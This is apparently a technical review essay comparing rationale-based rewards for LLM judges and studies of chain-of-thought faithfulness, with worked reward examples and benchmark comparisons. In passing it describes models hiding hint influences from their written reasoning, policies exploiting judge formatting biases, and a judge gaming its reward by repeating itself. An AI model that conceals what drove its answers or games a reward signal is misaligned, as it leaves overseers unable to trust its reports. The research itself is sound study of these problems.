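Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a cue doesn't prove an explanation is unfaithful. Many influences act at once in a model's computation, and a short text has to omit most of them, so an explanation can be incomplete and still describe part of what happened.

Their experiments use multiple-choice questions instead of judging. They added a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to that answer. In at least 80 per cent of these cases, the three small models they tested didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. The usual test counts all reasoning that omits the hint in these cases as unfaithful.

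Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether the reasoning still influenced the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same with the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The hint's effect has a direct and an indirect part:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

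The hint's indirect effect was measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the reasoning that the model had written under its influence. If that reasoning raises the probability of the hinted answer from 10 to 40 per cent, 30 percentage points of the hint's influence come through the text, even if it never mentions a professor. For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

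Sampling more explanations also produced more mentions. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for the other two models. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention in these small models. These results support the argument for some cues but not others, and they are little reassurance to someone who reads only one explanation.

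The two sides partly measure different things. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect is evidence of causal faithfulness.

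For a judge used in training, whether the stated reasons reveal what influenced the verdict matters more than whether they produce it. Suppose bullet points in one reply make a judge look harder for faults in the other, and it bases its verdict on the faults it writes down. The written reasons do produce the verdict, but a policy can still win by adding bullet points. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that a judge that writes its reasons first has already committed to a choice in that text, and the final verdict only copies it.

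### Whether writing reasons improves the verdict

If the verdict depends on the text before it, asking for rationales could make verdicts better or worse. *PRIMEAPE* tested this with twelve judges, which assessed relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. It scored them by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). Asking for rationales raised the mean score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately, with the largest drop (4.6 points) for truthfulness.

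Little of the gain comes from better judgement. Three weak judges, which often failed to give a readable verdict, gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of valid verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The other nine must have lost about half a point on average, and six of them did worse with rationales. Each judge answered only once per comparison, so small differences may be chance.

Rationales also did little to expose mistakes, because the judges wrote coherent arguments for the wrong answer. When a verdict was wrong, people who read only the rationale could tell which answer the judge favoured in 87 per cent of cases, and inferred the correct verdict in 2 per cent.

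Other results suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task and the judge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helped when a judge had to check steps, as in mathematics and code, but added little on simple factual questions. It also sometimes introduced irrelevant considerations. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing explanations generally made judges less consistent, though on harder comparisons a few of the strongest judges stayed about as consistent or became slightly more so.

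### What a reward on the text can train

A rationale reward depends only on the judge's text and its verdict. Two judges that write the same words and choose the same answer receive the same reward, even if one based its verdict on a wrong year in the rejected answer and the other on the answers' length. The reward can therefore train a judge to name the decisive reason, avoid false claims and choose the answer its reasons support, but it can't directly train the judge to base its verdict on those reasons.

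Wang and colleagues claim that RationaleRM supervises the "logical faithfulness" of the evaluation, but its gate only requires good reasons and a correct verdict to occur together. Without the gate, the verdicts sometimes contradicted the reasons.

Training on rationales may still change what the verdict depends on. A judge that has just written that response B gives the wrong year has that statement in its context when it chooses. Policies trained with the RM-NLHF and R-Align judges were also better, but this is only indirect evidence of such a change.

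A reward for faithfulness can't be based on the explanation's text alone. Cheah and colleagues point out that it can't use a fixed gold label, because the correct explanation depends on what influenced the particular model. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. The model receives a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence and the model's mention of it from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but training on random words improved results for a user's stated opinion only weakly, if at all.

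Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would answer without a hint. This improved detection of a hint's influence by about 35 points, but not for hints that argue against an answer.

Rewarding a model for relying on its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures this reliance by cutting the reasoning short and recording how much the probability of the final answer changes. When *CRoS* (2026) used this measure as a reward, the reasoning averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an outcome reward, and a smaller share of its steps was informative.

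Neither Cheah and colleagues nor Hase and Potts trained judges, but the idea is easy to apply to them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) already tests explanations of a reward model by adding the named behaviour to one answer, removing it from the other, and scoring both again. For a judge, a developer could add bullet points to one reply, then reward the judge for mentioning formatting in its rationale if the verdict changes and for not mentioning it if the verdict stays the same. On its own, this would also reward a judge that openly prefers bullet points. Adding a reward for giving the reasons in a gold judgement would favour a judge that decides by those reasons, at least for the features that the edits cover.

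## The methods compared on the same judgements and in each other's tests

RM-NLHF, RationaleRM, R-Align and EnGRICH can give the same judgement quite different rewards. An invented example has three judgements of one pair of answers, for which the reference lists four reasons. Judgement 1 has the right verdict and gives five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match the reference. Judgement 2 also has the right verdict, but none of its reasons match. Judgement 3 has the wrong verdict.

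RationaleRM's average precision for judgement 1 is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. RM-NLHF's F1 score is 6/9, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the judgement gets the whole bonus. EnGRICH's keypoint score leaves out the two unmatched reasons and is 6/7, so the judgement gets most of the bonus. R-Align gives 1 if its meta-judge finds the decisive reason among the three matches.

The table gives the rewards, which include a bonus of up to 0.5 for RM-NLHF and EnGRICH. Each figure in brackets is the reward minus the average of the three.

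| Reward | Judgement 1 | Judgement 2 | Judgement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.67) |
| R-Align | 1 (+0.67) | 0 (−0.33) | 0 (−0.33) |
| RationaleRM | 0.69 (+0.46) | 0 (−0.23) | 0 (−0.23) |
| RM-NLHF | 1.5 (+0.67) | 1 (+0.17) | 0 (−0.83) |
| EnGRICH | 1.43 (+0.62) | 1 (+0.19) | 0 (−0.81) |

RM-NLHF and RationaleRM also divide by the standard deviation, and R-Align's PPO subtracts a learned prediction instead of the average, but the signs stay the same.

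### Gate or bonus

The two gated rewards, R-Align's and RationaleRM's, lower the probability of judgement 2 by exactly as much as they lower that of the wrong judgement. The two bonus rewards raise it, but by much less than they raise the probability of judgement 1.

With a bonus reward, the direction depends on the rest of the group. Let $w$ be the share of judgements with a wrong verdict, $g$ the share that earn the full bonus, and $\lambda$ the size of the bonus. The average reward is $(1 - w) + \lambda g$. Judgement 2 earns 1, so its advantage before any scaling is

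$$1 - \big[(1 - w) + \lambda g\big] = w - \lambda g$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct verdict with bad reasons becomes more likely only if wrong verdicts are more than half as common as well-argued correct ones. In a group of eight with four well-argued correct judgements, three like judgement 2 and one wrong verdict, judgement 2 gets −0.125, so it becomes less likely. A bonus reward therefore mostly trains the judge to reach correct verdicts while it still gets many wrong, and starts to discourage bad reasons as wrong verdicts become rarer.

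The drawback is that wrong verdicts are most common on hard pairs, where a judge also guesses most, so a bonus reward is most likely to reinforce a lucky guess there.

A gated reward avoids this but depends more on the meta-judge. If judgement 2's reasons are sound but missing from the reference, it is scored like a wrong verdict under the gate, while under a bonus reward it only misses the extra 0.5. If no judgement in the group passes the gate, the judge can't learn which verdict was right.

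### Which changes to a rationale affect the reward

The four rewards also respond to different changes in judgement 1. The unmatched reasons in this table are true unless it says otherwise.

| Change to judgement 1 | R-Align | RationaleRM | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.43 |
| The three matching reasons come last | 1 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 1.43 |
| Three more unmatched reasons at the end | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.43 |
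| One unmatched reason contradicts the fourth reference reason | 0 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| The fourth reference reason is the decisive one | 0 | 0.69 | 1.5 or 1 | 1.43 |

Only RationaleRM's reward depends on the order of the reasons, and only RM-NLHF's falls when the judge pads its list of reasons. The last row, where the judge misses the decisive reason but finds the three lesser ones, matters most for spurious correctness. That judge keeps its full reward under RationaleRM and EnGRICH. Under RM-NLHF it loses the bonus only if the missing reason is a fatal error, because the comparing model then ignores all the other reasons. R-Align gives it no reward, but would also give no extra reward for the three lesser reasons if the judge had found the decisive one.

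### DeCert's ranking

DeCert uses no reference and ranks judgements instead of rewarding them. Suppose its checks score the three rationales 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 for quality. With the verdicts included, the total scores are 0.97, 0.77 and 0.17. The judgements with the highest and lowest totals form the DPO pair, so the judge learns to prefer judgement 1 to judgement 3, and judgement 2 is not used.

If judgement 3 also had the right verdict, the ranking would depend only on the rationales, and judgement 2 would be the rejected half of the pair. If judgement 1 were missing, judgement 2 would be the preferred half, and it could also be one of the examples that the judge imitates before DPO. So DeCert makes a correct verdict with bad reasons less likely only when every sampled verdict is correct. On hard pairs it can reinforce lucky guesses, just as a bonus reward can.

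Sun and colleagues built all the pairs before training began, so the judge couldn't learn to exploit the scores by trial and error, as RM-NLHF's judge did when it started to repeat itself. But the pairs contain only the mistakes of the models that wrote them, so they don't cover any new ones the judge makes as it changes.

### RM-NLHF and RationaleRM in EnGRICH's tests

The worked example can't show which reward trains the best judge. Li and colleagues compared the rewards most directly, by training judges with EnGRICH, RM-NLHF and RationaleRM's reward (which they call RC-GRPO). The first two columns of figures give the judges' average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and the other three give the results of policies trained with the 12-billion-parameter judges.

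| Judge's training | 4B judge | 12B judge | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RationaleRM's reward | 65.9 | 66.6 | 83.5 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Neither of the older methods clearly beat outcome-only training. RM-NLHF was ahead in seven of fourteen comparisons (seven benchmarks at two sizes) and behind in the other seven. In its own paper, it was ahead on all seven benchmarks, by 1.9 points on average. Sampling error in these averages is roughly half a point, so the differences here could be due to chance. A gain of 1.9 points would probably have been detectable.

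The policies differed just as little. Compared with the policy trained with the outcome-only judge, the RM-NLHF policy followed the instructions on two more of IFEval's 541 prompts, the RationaleRM policy on one fewer, and the EnGRICH policy on 18 more. In their own papers, both older methods had trained better policies than outcome-only judges did.

RationaleRM's reward needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, while the other judges trained on all 60,000. One pass over 12,000 pairs amounts to fewer than 190 updates, compared with more than 930 for the others. Given that disadvantage, the smaller judge did respectably to match outcome-only training. But Li and colleagues did not train an outcome-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs, and one might have done as well.

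The larger judge's biggest deficit was on RewardBench 2, where it scored 2 points below outcome-only training. This is consistent with its smaller training set, because the benchmark includes mathematics and safety, which the 48,000 missing pairs covered. The missing pairs explain the policies' results less well, because the policies trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, the same source as the judge's 12,000 pairs.

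The prompt may also have put RationaleRM at a disadvantage. RationaleRM's judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the checklists used to match them contain only faults. Li and colleagues' standard prompt asks for a concise analysis of both answers' strengths and weaknesses. If they also used it for RationaleRM's reward, every strength the judge mentioned took up a place in its list but could not match anything in the checklist.

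RM-NLHF had access to all 60,000 pairs, so its result must have other explanations. Its original version trained on about three times as many pairs and critiques. It also started from a DeepSeek-distilled model that reasons at length before answering, whereas Li and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. A judge that goes almost straight to its critique may have less chance to find the flaws described in the training critiques.

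The algorithms also differ. Wang and colleagues divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and Li and colleagues do not, which roughly halves the weight of a 0.5 bonus in groups where every verdict is correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because EnGRICH's own bonus worked under the same rule.

Li and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning settings for every method. This keeps the comparison simple, but the settings may suit EnGRICH better than the older methods, and the team had an interest in EnGRICH's success. Running each method with its original settings on the same data would show how much of the three-point lead depends on the shared settings.

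Li and colleagues also ran several released judges for reference. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, trained without a rationale reward, averaged 69.8 per cent, half a point below the larger EnGRICH judge. UniRRM-14B, another released judge, averaged 71.2 per cent. Differences in base models and training data can therefore matter as much as the rationale reward, so comparisons that change only the reward are more informative about its effect.

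### R-Align in DeCert's tests

*Judging the Justification* tests the released 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge against an outcome-only judge of the same size. On RM-Bench, R-Align scored 72.8 per cent and the outcome-only judge 73.5. On JudgeBench, they scored 48.6 and 48.3. These scores look like a poor result for R-Align, because it trained on 109,000 pairs and the outcome-only judge trained on a selection from about 12,000.

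The two judges differ in their whole training recipe as well as their reward. The outcome-only judge first imitated judgements that partly came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and then trained with DPO. R-Align's judge learned from its own judgements with PPO. A fair comparison would use the outcome-only judge that Lai and colleagues trained on R-Align's data. That judge and R-Align's were about equally accurate. At that size, R-Align's advantage was better rationales, which neither RM-Bench nor JudgeBench scores.

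R-Align's judge was 3.3 points ahead on RM-Bench's safety questions but 3.6 points behind on its chat questions. Formatting often misleads judges on the chat questions, so a judge trained to look past bullet points should do well there. But the chat section has only 129 prompts, so the gap may be due to chance.

The *RightDiff* experiment is a better outside test of R-Align's idea. In it, training with a modified gated reward beat outcome-only training on both verdicts and rationales.

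### Why scores from different papers don't compare

The methods can't be ranked by collecting their benchmark scores from different papers, as two released judges, GRAM-R² and RewardAnything-8B, show. The RationaleRM paper by Wang and colleagues copies these judges' scores from earlier papers, while *Judging the Justification* reports scores from its team's own runs.

| Judge | RM-Bench, RationaleRM paper | RM-Bench, DeCert paper | JudgeBench, RationaleRM paper | JudgeBench, DeCert paper |
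|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 69.8 | 81.0 | 43.7 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 83.1 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 51.1 |

The scores differ by up to 37 points between the two papers, and GRAM-R² leads on both benchmarks in one paper but trails on both in the other.

Part of the gap on JudgeBench comes from the scoring rule, because Sun and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the judge is right in both answer orders. But this rule can't easily account for all of GRAM-R²'s drop. A judge that is right 81 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders, is wrong on an average of 19 per cent of pairs in each order. Even if those errors never fell on the same pair, it would be right in both orders on 62 per cent of pairs, well above 43.7 per cent.

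The rule also doesn't apply to the RM-Bench figures, which are ordinary accuracy in both papers. On RM-Bench, GRAM-R² lost about 27 points in mathematics and 26 in code but only 3 in safety. Checking a calculation or a program takes more written working than recognising a harmful answer, so the judges probably reasoned less in Sun and colleagues' set-up. Different prompts could also have contributed.

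Copied scores also make the methods harder to compare. The JudgeBench score of 59.8 for GPT-4o in Sun and colleagues' table comes from the RationaleRM paper, which took it from the GRAM-R² paper. The same column includes scores that Sun and colleagues measured themselves with the stricter rule, so it can't show whether GPT-4o is better than the DeCert judge, which scored 52.0. RationaleRM's 1.2-point lead over GRAM-R² is also weak evidence that it is better, because one score was newly measured and the other was copied.

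The two scoring rules for RewardBench 2 also produce very different scores. Untrained Qwen3-8B got 82.7 per cent of single comparisons right in Lai and colleagues' tests. If its errors were independent, it would score about 57 per cent under Li and colleagues' stricter rule.

HelpSteer3 scores also vary between papers, even for a model without further training. Lai and colleagues measured 72.9 per cent accuracy for Qwen3-8B, and Sun and colleagues measured 65.2. The model's parameters were the same, so the 7.7-point difference comes entirely from how the two teams tested it. That difference is larger than most of the gains these papers report for their methods.

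Comparing each method's improvement over its starting model, instead of its final score, doesn't solve the problem, because a weak set-up for the starting model can make any method look effective. On HelpSteer3, R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge was 0.2 points more accurate than untrained Qwen3-8B in Lai and colleagues' tests and 5.2 points more accurate in Sun and colleagues'. The judge scored 73.1 and 70.4, so most of the apparent improvement in the second test comes from the untrained model's lower score.
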